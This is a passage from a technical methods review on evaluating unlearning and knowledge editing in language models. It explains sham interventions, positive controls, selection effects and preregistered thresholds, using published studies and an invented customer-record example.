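ROME and MEMIT almost always succeeded but left the model neglecting most of the other answers. SERAC, which stores edits in an external memory, had the lowest distortion but succeeded only half the time. Evaluators therefore have to confirm that the first edit worked, because a method that does nothing would also leave the model exactly as it started.

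Round-Edit cannot estimate a locality test's false failure rate, because a model that fails to return to its original state shows a real side effect of editing. Round-Edit also involves two edits, so its result may overstate the damage from one edit, or understate it if the second edit cancels the first one's side effects.

Another control is to reverse the edit in the weights. *OneEdit* (2024), a system that keeps a model's edits consistent with a database of facts, stores the parameters of each edit and removes an old edit before replacing it. Removing an edit this way should restore the model's original weights, so its score should match the first baseline except for rounding and sampling noise. A larger difference would point to a fault in the storage or scoring.

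### Keeping only the questions the model passed

Evaluators can avoid testing knowledge the model never had by keeping only the questions it answers correctly. But even without an edit, the model's score on those questions tends to drop on the next run, and the drop can be large when the model samples its answers. If the unedited model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and the evaluator keeps that question after one correct answer, the model's expected score on the next run is still 80%. Compared with the 100% recorded at selection, that looks like a 20-point loss.

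For a set of questions with pass probabilities p, the expected loss on the kept questions is

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

Suppose a model always passes 50 questions and passes another 50 half the time. If we keep only the questions it passes in one run, about 75 remain, and on the next run it should get 62.5 of those right, or 83%. This looks like a loss of 17 points, although the expected score on all 100 questions is 75% both times. Keeping only questions passed five times out of five would reduce the apparent loss to about 1.5 points, because few of the uncertain questions would remain. The model would still pass those only half the time.

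The negative ripple rate has the same problem even without a filter. If a model samples its answers and answers each question correctly 80% of the time, it will be right on one run and wrong on the next for about 16% of the questions (0.8 × 0.2). Evaluators should measure this rate between two runs of the unedited model before attributing it to an edit.

Greedy decoding prevents an unedited model from losing correct answers between reruns. In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) tested the removal of memorised email addresses. They kept an address only if the model reproduced it exactly within 50 tokens under greedy decoding, which left 205 of 1,631 addresses for Llama-3-8B. The retention score is the share of addresses not targeted for removal that the edited model still reproduces. The original model reproduced all of these addresses, so the edited model gets an address right exactly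 when it gives the same address as the original.

The unedited model scored 100 ± 0.00 over six random splits of the addresses. After unlearning with REVS, the score was 65.7, and sampling noise cannot explain the drop.

The selection effect can still return once the weights change. The filter keeps addresses that the model barely reproduced and drops those it barely missed. A harmless weight change could make the model miss an address that the filter kept, but any dropped address that it now reproduces is no longer in the test to offset the loss. To measure this effect, evaluators would have to score a control with a harmless weight change on the same 205 addresses.

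Testing edits only on questions that a model failed can understate its score before editing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, used this filter because they wanted to test edits only on facts that a model had wrong, and unedited Llama2-7B already scored 61% on one common dataset. Each model therefore scored 0% before editing, but the unedited models answered some of the same questions correctly when the questions were reworded. For the reworded questions, the gain from an edit has to be measured from that higher score. If answers are sampled, scores on the original wording would also rise without any edit, because a model that answers a question correctly 20% of the time can fail it during filtering and pass it on the next run.

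## Sham interventions and positive controls

Comparing an edited model with the unedited one shows how much its answers changed, but not why. Many skills share the same weights, so a lower score on a deleted topic may come from the loss of that topic or from general damage that any equally strong change would have caused.

A sham intervention, an equally strong but untargeted change to the model, helps to separate target-specific loss from general damage. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about the target correctly before any change, 30% after unlearning, and 65% after the sham. Unlearning lowered accuracy by 50 points, but only 35 of those are specific to the target.

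In a retention test, a sham can explain damage, but it doesn't make the damage acceptable. If an edit and its sham both lower the mathematics score by 5 points, the choice of target did not cause the loss, but users still get a model that scores 5 points lower.

Raj's steering experiments make general damage of this kind plausible. Across 56 settings, prediction error on Wikipedia text rose with the strength of the intervention (rank correlation 0.82). This evidence is indirect, because Raj used sham interventions to test the steered behaviour, not the damage.

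### Three ways to match a sham

Raj steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. The method uses questions with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The evaluator averages the differences between the model's activations for the two answers, then adds the resulting direction to the activations in one layer while the model runs. The gain is the change in the probability of the intended answer when the model has to choose between the two.

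Raj chose layers and strengths on other data, then tested 109 settings. Their mean gain was 12.4 percentage points. Raj then compared each setting with three kinds of sham, using 20 directions of each kind.

Raj drew random directions and scaled them to the same length as the targeted one. This rules out the explanation that any change of that size would have produced the gain.

To shuffle the labels, Raj swapped the two answers in each pair with probability one half before averaging, then rescaled the result to the original length. This keeps the examples and the calculation the same but makes the contrast between the answers inconsistent. If the gain came from the choice of examples or from the procedure, these shams should produce it too.

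Raj adjusted the strength of random directions until they changed the model's predictions on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours as much as the targeted direction did, to within 10% in KL divergence. This rules out the explanation that the behaviour shifted only because the model's output changed in general.

| Sham | Mean gain of the shams | Settings where the targeted gain exceeded the shams' 97.5th percentile |
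|---|---|---|
| Equal size | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Equal disruption | 0.003 | 84% |

The means would tend to be this close to zero even if each sham had a large effect, because a random direction is as likely as its opposite, so gains and losses cancel. The last column is more informative because it accounts for the spread.

By that measure, shuffled labels were the hardest comparison, and only 53% of the settings on Llama 3.1 passed it. This may be partly because the shams retain some of the targeted direction. With 600 pairs, random swapping typically leaves a surplus of about 24 pairs in one orientation, so about 4% of the targeted direction remains. The other differences between pairs also mostly cancel, so this remnant can make up a large part of the sham vector that Raj scales back to full length. Some shuffled shams would then steer towards the behaviour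 and others away from it.

Twenty shams per comparison are also too few for a 2.5% threshold, because the smallest possible p-value from ranking against 20 controls is 1/21, or 4.8%. Reaching 2.5% would take 39 shams. Raj therefore treats the last column as descriptive. If the targeted directions were no different from random ones, about 5 to 10 of the 109 settings would exceed the percentile, assuming the usual interpolation between ranked values, but between 79 and 105 did. The settings are not independent, since they come from only 28 combinations of model and behaviour, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. The evidence for any single setting remains weak.

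### When the sham has an effect of its own

The only sham in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* was a random direction, and it shifted the results. The researchers steered OLMo-3.1-32B to write stories with more or fewer social events, which change the relations between characters. They generated 100 stories per condition and measured the average share of social events. The table gives differences in percentage points at the two highest steering strengths.

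| Comparison | Second-highest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, against no steering | −6.6 | −7.8 |
| Steering towards social events, against no steering | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Steering towards social events, against the random direction | +23.7 | +33.9 |
| Steering away from social events, against no steering | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Steering away from social events, against the random direction | −17.8 | −24.9 |

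The random direction lowered the share of social events, so it accounts for about a quarter of the apparent effect of steering away from them. Comparing with no steering therefore understates the effect of steering towards them.

This result is compatible with Raj's near-zero averages, because the effects of individual directions can cancel over many draws. The researchers call their single direction a limited control. They used the same direction at both strengths, so the two shifts do not count as two shams. Another random direction might have raised the share by 7 points, which would have reversed both corrections. Subtracting the effect of one sham can therefore replace one error with another.

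The pilot for this study also shows how an equal-size sham can fail. When the researchers steered Gemma-4-31B at the two highest strengths, every story degenerated and contained no recognisable events. The share of social events fell by the same amount whether they steered towards such events or away from them (23.7 points at the lower of the two strengths). Steering in a random direction of equal length left every story intact. If the researchers had steered only away from social events, with only the random direction as a control, the fall would have looked like a specific effect. Steering in the opposite direction showed that it was not specific, and a sham matched for disruption probably would have too.

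A sham also has to use the same model as the targeted intervention. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, studied models that give up a correct answer when a user objects. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing an internal direction associated with this behaviour lowered its rate by 4.8 points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). Their negative control used a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and removed a direction that had failed their validation test in that model. The rate fell by 2.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1.

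They conclude that the intervention does more than disturb the model. But the control's interval includes a fall of 4.8 points, so it cannot exclude a general effect as large as the targeted one. The smaller model may also respond differently to the same kind of disturbance. Removing random directions from the 7-billion-parameter model would have been a better control.

### Capping the effect of random interventions

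Subtracting a sham's effect assumes that general and targeted effects are additive, which may not hold when a model is in a fragile state. *Prune to Probe* (Qi and Jiang, 2026) discards such cases.

One method determines when a reasoning model can stop after stating an answer. For Qwen3-8B, it temporarily switches off 256 internal coordinates that seem to keep the model going, then measures the stop margin, which is the raw score of the token that ends the reasoning minus the highest score of any other token. It also switches off two random sets of coordinates, with the same number in each layer.

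Let h_B be the margin without any intervention, h_T the margin after the targeted one, and h_R1 and h_R2 the margins after the random ones. The rule uses two quantities:

c = h_T − max(h_R1, h_R2)

d = max(|h_R1 − h_B|, |h_R2 − h_B|)

Here c is how far the targeted effect exceeds the stronger random effect, and d is the largest shift that a random intervention caused. On mathematics problems, the model may stop based on this probe only if c is at least 6 and d is at most 0.75. Two invented cases illustrate the effect of the cap on d.

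| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Random set 1 | −4.8 | −3.0 |
| Random set 2 | −5.3 | −5.2 |
| Targeted set | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| c | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| d | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Verdict | Accept | Discard |

Case B has the larger targeted effect, even after subtraction, but the rule discards it because a random intervention moved the margin by 2.0. If arbitrary changes have effects of that size, the targeted response is hard to interpret. However, the rule also discards some cases with a real effect. In a test of unlearning, a discarded case would correspond to a verdict of "inconclusive".

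Two random sets are often too few to reveal a fragile state. If 30% of random sets would exceed the cap in a given state, two sets would both stay under it 49% of the time (0.7²), and ten sets would all stay under it about 3% of the time.

On 512 attempts at MATH problems not used to develop the rule, the probe stopped the model 86 times, each time with a correct answer. This result reflects the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the cap contributed. On multiple-choice questions, where Qi and Jiang used a stricter cap of 0.4375 and several further checks, 71 of the 190 early stops kept a wrong answer. The targeted response predicted correctness no better than chance (AUC 0.502). The comparison with random sets shows that an effect depends on the chosen coordinates, but it doesn't show what the effect means for the answer.

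### Shams for weight edits

All of these interventions change a model's activations while it runs, so they don't show how large an effect a sham weight change would have. Steering adds the same vector whatever the input, whereas an edit changes how a layer responds to each input. The reasoning behind the three matches still applies, but evaluators would have to redefine each match for weight changes.

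An equal-size sham would be a random weight change in the same layers with the same total size. Many editing methods change a layer in only a few directions, so the sham should change the same number of directions. Spreading the same total over all directions might disturb the model less.

The closest equivalent of shuffled labels is to run the same unlearning method on an equal number of unrelated records and then test the original target. This keeps the procedure the same and changes only which records it removes. Each sham requires a full unlearning run, so an evaluator will have few of them, while random weight changes take little enough compute to produce dozens.

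An evaluator can build a sham edit by scaling a random weight change until it alters predictions on unrelated text as much as the real edit does. This sham suits a forgetting test but not a locality test on the same text, because the scaling gives the sham and the real edit the same locality score.

A cap on sham effects could serve as an admissibility threshold. If weight changes unrelated to the target often lower the forgetting score by 15 points, researchers cannot use the test to attribute a 15-point drop to unlearning in that model.

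### Null acceptance, positive acceptance and consequence agreement

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) defines three rates for judging a test that accepts or rejects scientific claims. Null cases lack the property the test is supposed to detect, and positive cases have it.

- The null acceptance rate is the share of null cases that the test accepts: null cases accepted / all null cases.
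- The positive acceptance rate is the share of positive cases that the test accepts: positive cases accepted / all positive cases.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted cases, leaving out the known nulls, that a separate test of a predicted consequence supports: P(H = 1 | G = 1, not a null), where G is the original test and H the separate one.

If "accepting" a case means reporting a defect in a model, the null acceptance rate is the false failure rate and the positive acceptance rate is the sensitivity. Consequence agreement is then the share of reported defects that independent evidence confirms.

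One of the paper's experiments uses a common test for simplified descriptions of physical systems, which checks whether the simplified variables predict their own future. Setting every variable to zero passes perfectly because zero always predicts zero, much as a collapsed model can pass a forgetting test. The test accepted 47 of 72 null descriptions, a null acceptance rate of 65%. When a second test also required the description to preserve measurements chosen beforehand, the two tests together accepted none of the 72 nulls and all 24 correct descriptions.

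Another experiment had no such problem with nulls, but its rate of consequence agreement was low. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal signals into thousands of features, on two layers in each of two Pythia models. They associated each feature with the token most over-represented as the next token when the feature was active. The association passed the test if the token was more than four times as frequent as usual.

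This test rejected all 16 null features, four in each layer. Even if the 16 cases are independent, the upper bound on its null acceptance rate is 17%. The nulls were also easy to reject, and the paper itself says that this set "tests little". Some were noisy copies of real features, but the noise had reduced their over-representation from 137–187 times to at most 1.2 times.

The researchers then examined the 150 features with the strongest associations in each layer. They removed each feature's contribution from the model and measured how much worse the model predicted the associated token (ΔL_C) and all other tokens (ΔL_other). The ablation supported an association if ΔL_C was above zero and

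(ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / standard error > 1.96

Each sham ablation removed a feature that was about as active as the original but associated with a different token, and its effect was measured on the original token. Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and a suitable match. Ablation supported the association for 45% of these features, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The original test therefore carries information about what features do, but more than half of the associations it accepted failed the ablation test.

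Some of those associations may still be correct. When the researchers instead activated each feature where it was normally inactive, 65% of the features had the predicted effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The agreement rate therefore depends on which consequence the evaluator chooses and on how well the second test detects it.

### Positive controls for sensitivity

A test that never reports a defect has a false failure rate of zero, so a low false failure rate does not show that a test is sensitive. Evaluators can measure sensitivity only on cases with a real effect.

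*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* built positive controls for its ablation test. For each associated token, it calculated the direction in which the model's score for that token rises fastest. Removing this direction should harm predictions of that token more than predictions of other tokens. The paper counted how often the ablation test detected this effect and how often the removal had the opposite effect.

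| Model and layer | Positive controls detected | Opposite effect | Accepted features supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |

The detection rate ranged from 7% to 100% across layers, while the rate for matched controls was at most 2% in every layer. In the layer with the 7% rate, the removal did not have its intended effect in 93% of cases, so that rate is not a fair estimate of sensitivity. The same test supported 42% of the ordinary features in that layer, so it could evidently detect effects there. A positive control needs its own check that the effect is present, ideally using a different measurement from the one under test.

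The researchers therefore used the positive controls only for the two layers of the smaller model, where the test detected 90% of them and supported 40% of the accepted features. If the test detects 90% of real effects and almost never reports a false one, the true share of features with a specific effect is about 44% (0.40/0.90). If it detects only 50%, the true share is 80%. The 90% may be too high, partly because the researchers chose these layers using the same score that determines detection. The positive controls may also have stronger effects than ordinary features.

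An easy positive control can pass even when a test has little power. Aamir and Bin Adil checked their search for a capitulation direction by looking for a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. That direction reached an AUC of 1.000 in all eight models, and they interpret each failure to find a usable capitulation direction as evidence that there was none. But the capitulation directions scored only between 0.57 and 0.78. The control was perfect even in the smallest model, where only 17 questions were usable and they call the test underpowered. It shows that the procedure was working, but not that it could detect a weak signal.

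For an unlearning test, a model that retains every fact targeted for deletion is an equally easy control. A more useful series would contain models that retain 5%, 10% and 25% of the facts. The evaluator could then find the smallest retained fraction that the test detects in, say, 80% of models, and compare it with the largest fraction that would be acceptable.

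## Rules fixed before the intervention is run

Error rates measured on controls apply only if evaluators fix the rules before seeing the result. Suppose a team has five retention tests. Each fails 5% of sound models and detects 80% of damaged ones, and their errors are independent. If the team chooses its test afterwards, a damaged model can pass whenever at least one test misses the damage. That happens 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5), compared with 20% for a single test chosen in advance. A critic who chooses the least favourable test could fail a sound model 23% of the time instead of 5%. Both could defend their choice because all five tests are reasonable.

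If the evaluator chooses a threshold after running the intervention, a small shift can turn a narrow failure into a pass. Preregistration prevents this by having the evaluator write down the rules beforehand, ideally with a date that others can check.

| What the plan must fix | What a team could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| Controls | Dismiss inconvenient controls as bad training runs |
| Questions and scoring | Drop the questions on which the edited model did badly |
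| Error rate | Move the threshold just past the model's score |
| Tolerance | Call whatever loss it finds acceptable |
| Corrections for several tests | Count only the tests it reports |
| What happens to a test that fails its controls | Cite it anyway when it supports the preferred verdict |

### K-Bench's protocol

*K-Bench* is a detailed example of such a plan. Yu and colleagues place invented personal data in a model's weights, in its prompt or in a source it can search. A query counts as a leak if the secret appears anywhere in the agent's visible output. For each method, they ask 200 questions about people to forget and 200 about people to keep. On the main Llama model they use three seeds, for 600 questions of each kind. They then use McNemar's test to compare each result with the untouched agent's result on the same question.

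The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is applied separately to the forgetting tests and the retention tests, because the procedure becomes more lenient as small p-values accumulate. Suppose there are 20 tests of each kind, and all 20 forgetting tests have tiny p-values. On a joint list, the smallest retention p-value would rank 21st, with a limit of 2.6% (21 × 5%/40). On a separate list, its limit would be 0.25% (5%/20). Combining the lists would therefore let successful forgetting raise the limit for reporting damage to retained knowledge about tenfold.

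The plan also fixes these thresholds. An agent failure is a run that ends without a properly formed answer.

| Measurement | Requirement | If a method or model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks from the untouched agent | At least 10% of queries | No verdict |
| Reduction in leaks | Significant and at least twofold | No credit for forgetting |
| Change in retained answers | Less than 5 points | Forgetting is not selective |
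| Agent failures | Below 50% of queries | Collapse |
| Entry to a separate ranking | At least 80% of retained answers kept, at most 20 points more agent failures | Not ranked |

The first rule prevented a misleading result on Mistral-7B. With the secrets in its prompt, the unmodified agent revealed them on only 5% of queries. A method that corrupts the input reduced this to zero and would have received full credit for forgetting, but K-Bench gave no verdict because there was too little leakage to remove.

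The requirement of a twofold reduction also ruled out a false positive that a rule based on significance alone would have counted as forgetting. As a sham intervention, the researchers added random noise to the model's activations. When the agent searched free text, the noise lowered leaks from 60.2% to 56.8%, with a corrected p-value of 0.02.

Yu and colleagues calculate that 600 queries give a better than 95% chance of detecting a 30% relative reduction in leaks, if the paired results have a correlation of 0.7. By a normal approximation, this holds when the untouched agent leaks on at least about 12% of queries. At the minimum leak rate of 10%, the chance is about 92%. The researchers often used only one seed and 200 queries on the other two models, which would lower the chance at the minimum leak rate to about 50%. Most of the measured leak rates were much higher than the minimum, so the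 low chance of detection affects few results.

The power calculation does not cover retention. Suppose 10% of the retained answers change and the score drops by 5 points. The test would detect the drop 97% of the time with 600 independent queries, but only 61% of the time with 200.

Whether the 600 queries are independent depends on what the seeds change. The agent decodes greedily, so three seeds on the same questions would give mostly the same results, and 600 queries would count as little more than 200. The published scores suggest that each seed draws different questions. On database lookups, one method's leak rate was 90.5% in each of two runs of 200 queries but 85.7% over all three seeds, so the other two seeds must have averaged about 83%. That gap of 7 points is larger than the difference between repeat runs of the same setting, which never exceeded 4 points.

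Three random draws of 200 from the 3,200 questions would contain about 563 different ones. Some would concern the same person, since each person has four questions. Even if all questions about a person gave the same result, the 600 results would be worth roughly 350 independent ones. In a smaller check on more realistic records, at least 111 of 360 results repeat a question, because there were only 249 people, with one question each. The repeats hardly matter there, since leaks fell from 99.4% to zero, but the 600-query test would understate the uncertainty in a borderline case.

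A different weakness of the 5-point retention rule is that it uses only the observed change. The answer filter from the Gill example lowered retained answers from 73.7% to 70.0% when the secrets were in Llama's weights. This net loss of 22 answers in 600 is within the tolerance. But if it included even two gains, the 90% interval would include losses above 5 points, so an equivalence test would not confirm that the loss was acceptable.

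A threshold fixed in advance can still be a poor one, as the collapse rule shows. On Llama, the untouched agent failed on 50.5% of queries in the main comparison, and a model retrained without the secrets failed on 63% in another experiment. Both counted as collapsed under the 50% rule, so K-Bench had to exempt the untouched agent. Of the 20 published methods tested on Llama, 16 received the collapse label, although two of these had failure rates only 2.5 and 7.5 points above the untouched agent's. Yu and colleagues recognise this and advise reading the label together with the added failures. Running the untouched agent before choosing the threshold would have revealed the problem.

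### Testing whether the skill was there

A retention test also needs a check that the model had the skill in the first place. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, converted Qwen3.5-0.8B into a model whose linear layers use only three distinct weight values each. They then measured how much of the original model's performance survived. A task counted only if the converted model met two conditions, where SE is the standard error:

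accuracy > max(chance, majority share) + 2 SE

balanced accuracy > chance + 2 SE

The majority share is the score for always giving the most common answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class of answer. Both models scored 62.7% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but this is not evidence of retention, because the converted model gave the same answer every time and its score was the majority share. It got one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so its balanced accuracy was 50%, which is chance level.

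The same happened on CoLA, a grammar test, and MRPC, a paraphrase test. Ten tasks met both conditions, and their mean retention was 77.1%. Adding the three constant-answer tasks at 100% each would have raised the mean to 82.4%.

However, Malik and colleagues applied these conditions to the converted model. If conversion destroys a skill, the task drops out of the average instead of lowering it. On ARC-Challenge, the original model scored 38.5% and the converted one 27.1%, just below the 27.8% threshold even before the margin is added. That looks like a lost skill, but the task is not among the ten in the average. For a retention claim, evaluators should apply the check to the original model and keep every task that model passes. The researchers do report the excluded tasks separately and warn that the 77.1% figure applies to a selected subset.

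The ratio also overstates how much performance the converted model kept, because guessing or always giving the most common answer would earn part of each score. On the ten tasks, the original model averaged 25.1 points above that baseline and the converted model averaged 11.6, so it kept less than half of the margin.

Changing the scoring after seeing a result can create a new fault. The converted model first scored 23.0% on MMLU because it answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions, so the researchers switched to comparing the probabilities of the full answers. Under the new scoring, the converted model got 27.3% and the original model got 27.0%, down from 44.7% when scored by answer letter. The apparent retention of 101% means that neither model showed the skill under the new scoring. Malik and colleagues found the loss by predicting the correct answers from the models' internal signals instead.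 Testing the new scoring on the original model first would have ruled it out for this task before the comparison.

### Stopping when a screen is not met

Some plans require the experiment to stop if the model fails a preliminary check. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, wanted to know whether a model represents operations such as "next" and "previous" in a way that carries over from numbers to letters. The intervention takes the difference between the model's internal signals for two operations on a number and adds it to the signals for a letter. It works if the answer shifts from the next letter towards the previous one. The result is hard to interpret if the model can't perform the operations without the intervention.

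During screening, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the required answer on 61% of 720 prompts, and only 11 of 36 groups of prompts passed. Shan therefore did not run the planned intervention. A redesigned study defined 36 candidate effects and split the experiment into two parts, with the second part's data inaccessible until the first was complete. One candidate passed both.

A team that stops can try again, but the new attempt needs its own rules and data that did not influence those rules. The report should also mention the failed screen, as Shan's does. Otherwise a team could redesign its study repeatedly and report only the version that worked.

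The redesigned study also shows why a plan must specify how to treat tests that are not admitted. Only 6 of the 36 candidates met the behavioural requirements in the second part. Shan kept the other 30 in the Holm correction with a p-value of 1, and three candidates survived. If the correction had covered only the six, five would have survived. The two additional survivors had already passed the first part, so the number passing both parts could have risen from one to three if they also met the remaining conditions. Either choice is defensible, because admission depended on the model's ordinary answers and not on the intervention's effect. Researchers therefore need to fix the choice in the plan before they can see which option gives the more convenient result.

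Shan recorded the rules in a private audit trail. Shan acknowledges that this is not a public registration, so readers have to trust that the rules were set before the intervention was run.

### When one answer is worth five points

An evaluator with few test questions may be unable to set the intended error rate. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) removed single steps of a model's written reasoning from its weights to see whether its answer changed. They checked for side effects by asking each altered model the same 20 held-out questions and counting how many answers stayed the same, so each changed answer lowered the score by 5 percentage points.

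They required an average score of at least 95%, after rounding, when choosing how strongly to unlearn. Suppose an evaluator applied the same floor to each model separately, and that untouched refits changed 3% of their answers. A refit would fail if two or more of its 20 answers changed. The probability of that is

1 − 0.97^20 − 20 × 0.03 × 0.97^19 = 12%

With 20 questions, the evaluator can't set the failure rate for refits to exactly 5%. Any floor above 90% and up to 95% allows one changed answer. Allowing none would fail 46% of the refits, and allowing two would fail 2%. More questions would reduce both false failures and false passes.

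| True share of answers changed | Models below the 95% floor with 20 questions | With 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12% | 4% |
| 10% | 61% | 99% |

Averaging over many altered models, as Tutek and colleagues do, avoids the 12% problem, because the measured average would rarely fall below the floor if the true average were 97%. The result still depends on the 20 questions. If two answers to one of them are nearly tied, the model's choice can change in model after model and lower the average by up to 5 points. Tutek and colleagues also point out that some held-out questions may need the removed information, so the check can be too strict.

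Shan's screen is similarly coarse. A candidate needs at least 14 correct answers out of 16 in each of four groups. A model with 90% true accuracy and independent errors would reach that threshold in any one group 79% of the time, but in all four only 39% of the time.

### An invented case from start to finish

In an invented example, a company wants to unlearn 200 randomly chosen customer records from a small fine-tuned model as a trial. Retraining takes an hour, so an evaluator can run many controls.

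The company decides that a model still holding a quarter of the records would be unacceptable. The plan therefore requires a test that detects at least 80% of such models and wrongly flags at most 10% of models that never had the records. Of the three candidates, test A uses reworded questions about the records, and test B checks whether the model completes the records word for word. Test C measures how much lower the model's prediction error is on the 200 records than on 200 unused ones from the same pool.

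The evaluator trains 30 reference models without the records and 20 positive controls with 50 of the records, chosen at random, left in. Each test starts with its usual pass mark. Under the plan, the evaluator drops any test that fails more than 3 reference models or misses more than 4 positive controls.

| Test | References that fail, of 30 | Positive controls detected, of 20 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
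| A | 7 | 19 | Drop for noise |
| B | 0 | 8 | Drop for lack of sensitivity |
| C | 2 | 20 | Keep |

Test A has an estimated false failure rate of 23%, perhaps because some answers can be inferred from the remaining records. Test B never fails a reference but misses 12 of the 20 positive controls.

The references' scores on test C average 0.01 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The plan calls for a threshold that a new reference would exceed about 1% of the time. With 30 references and normally distributed scores, that threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.11 nats.

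Because this threshold comes from the first batch, the evaluator checks it on a second batch of 50 new references and 30 new positive controls. The plan allows at most one reference to fail and requires test C to detect at least 28 positive controls. These are the weakest results that would show, with 95% confidence for each, that both error requirements hold. One reference fails and test C detects 29 positive controls, so the false failure rate is at most about 9% and the sensitivity is at least about 85%. The evaluator admits the test and publishes the threshold before the company runs its unlearning method.

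The unlearned model scores 0.12 nats on test C and fails. The report reads: "Test C detected traces of the deleted records (score 0.12, threshold 0.11). Tests A and B did not pass their controls, so we did not use them." If the threshold had not been fixed beforehand, a threshold of three standard deviations (0.13 nats) would have looked just as reasonable, and the model would have passed. If test C had failed its second batch, the verdict would have been "inconclusive" whatever the model scored.

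The plan also has to limit the number of further attempts. The control results are consistent with the test missing up to 15% of unacceptable models. Suppose it misses 15% and its errors are independent. If the company tried five unacceptable settings, each leaving a quarter of the records in the model, the chance of at least one passing would be 56%.

The measured rates apply only to this base model, this kind of record and this training procedure, and they may not hold for records that an unlearning method has merely suppressed. The evaluator also needs a retention test admitted in the same way, because a collapsed model would pass test C.

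### Fixed tolerances and tolerances from controls

In the hypothetical case, the company decided how much remaining capability was unacceptable, and the controls determined the threshold for detecting it. Many plans use only a judgment about what is acceptable or only controls.

A fixed tolerance can reflect what matters to users, does not loosen when training is noisy, and lets readers compare studies. But someone has to justify the number, and a sound model may be unable to meet it, as with K-Bench's collapse rule. Checking the number on retrained models first, as Gulati and Wunder did, reduces that risk.

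A tolerance derived from controls adapts to the model and the test, and with enough controls it has a known false failure rate. But it is uncertain when there are few controls, and it can be looser than users would accept, as it was for Yang and Yeung's Qwen models.

Preregistration works with either kind, because a plan can fix a formula before the number exists. Yu and colleagues did this when they tested whether the place where a secret is stored determines how it leaks. They set the threshold at twice the largest average difference between seeds within one storage place. The controls then gave a threshold of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the six pairs of storage places exceeded it, and the researchers had exempted the sixth in advance because both places were forms of search.

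For a pass or fail verdict, it is better to base the tolerance on consequences and use the controls to decide whether the test is precise enough to apply it. K-Bench's repeat runs allow a rough check of precision, but only for the search settings. Leak rates differed by at most 4 points between repeats, slightly less than the 5-point retention tolerance. Agent failure rates differed by up to 11 points, well within the 20 points that the ranking allows. But Yu and colleagues also tried a stricter ranking that allows only 10, under which the same method could qualify on one run and be excluded on the next.
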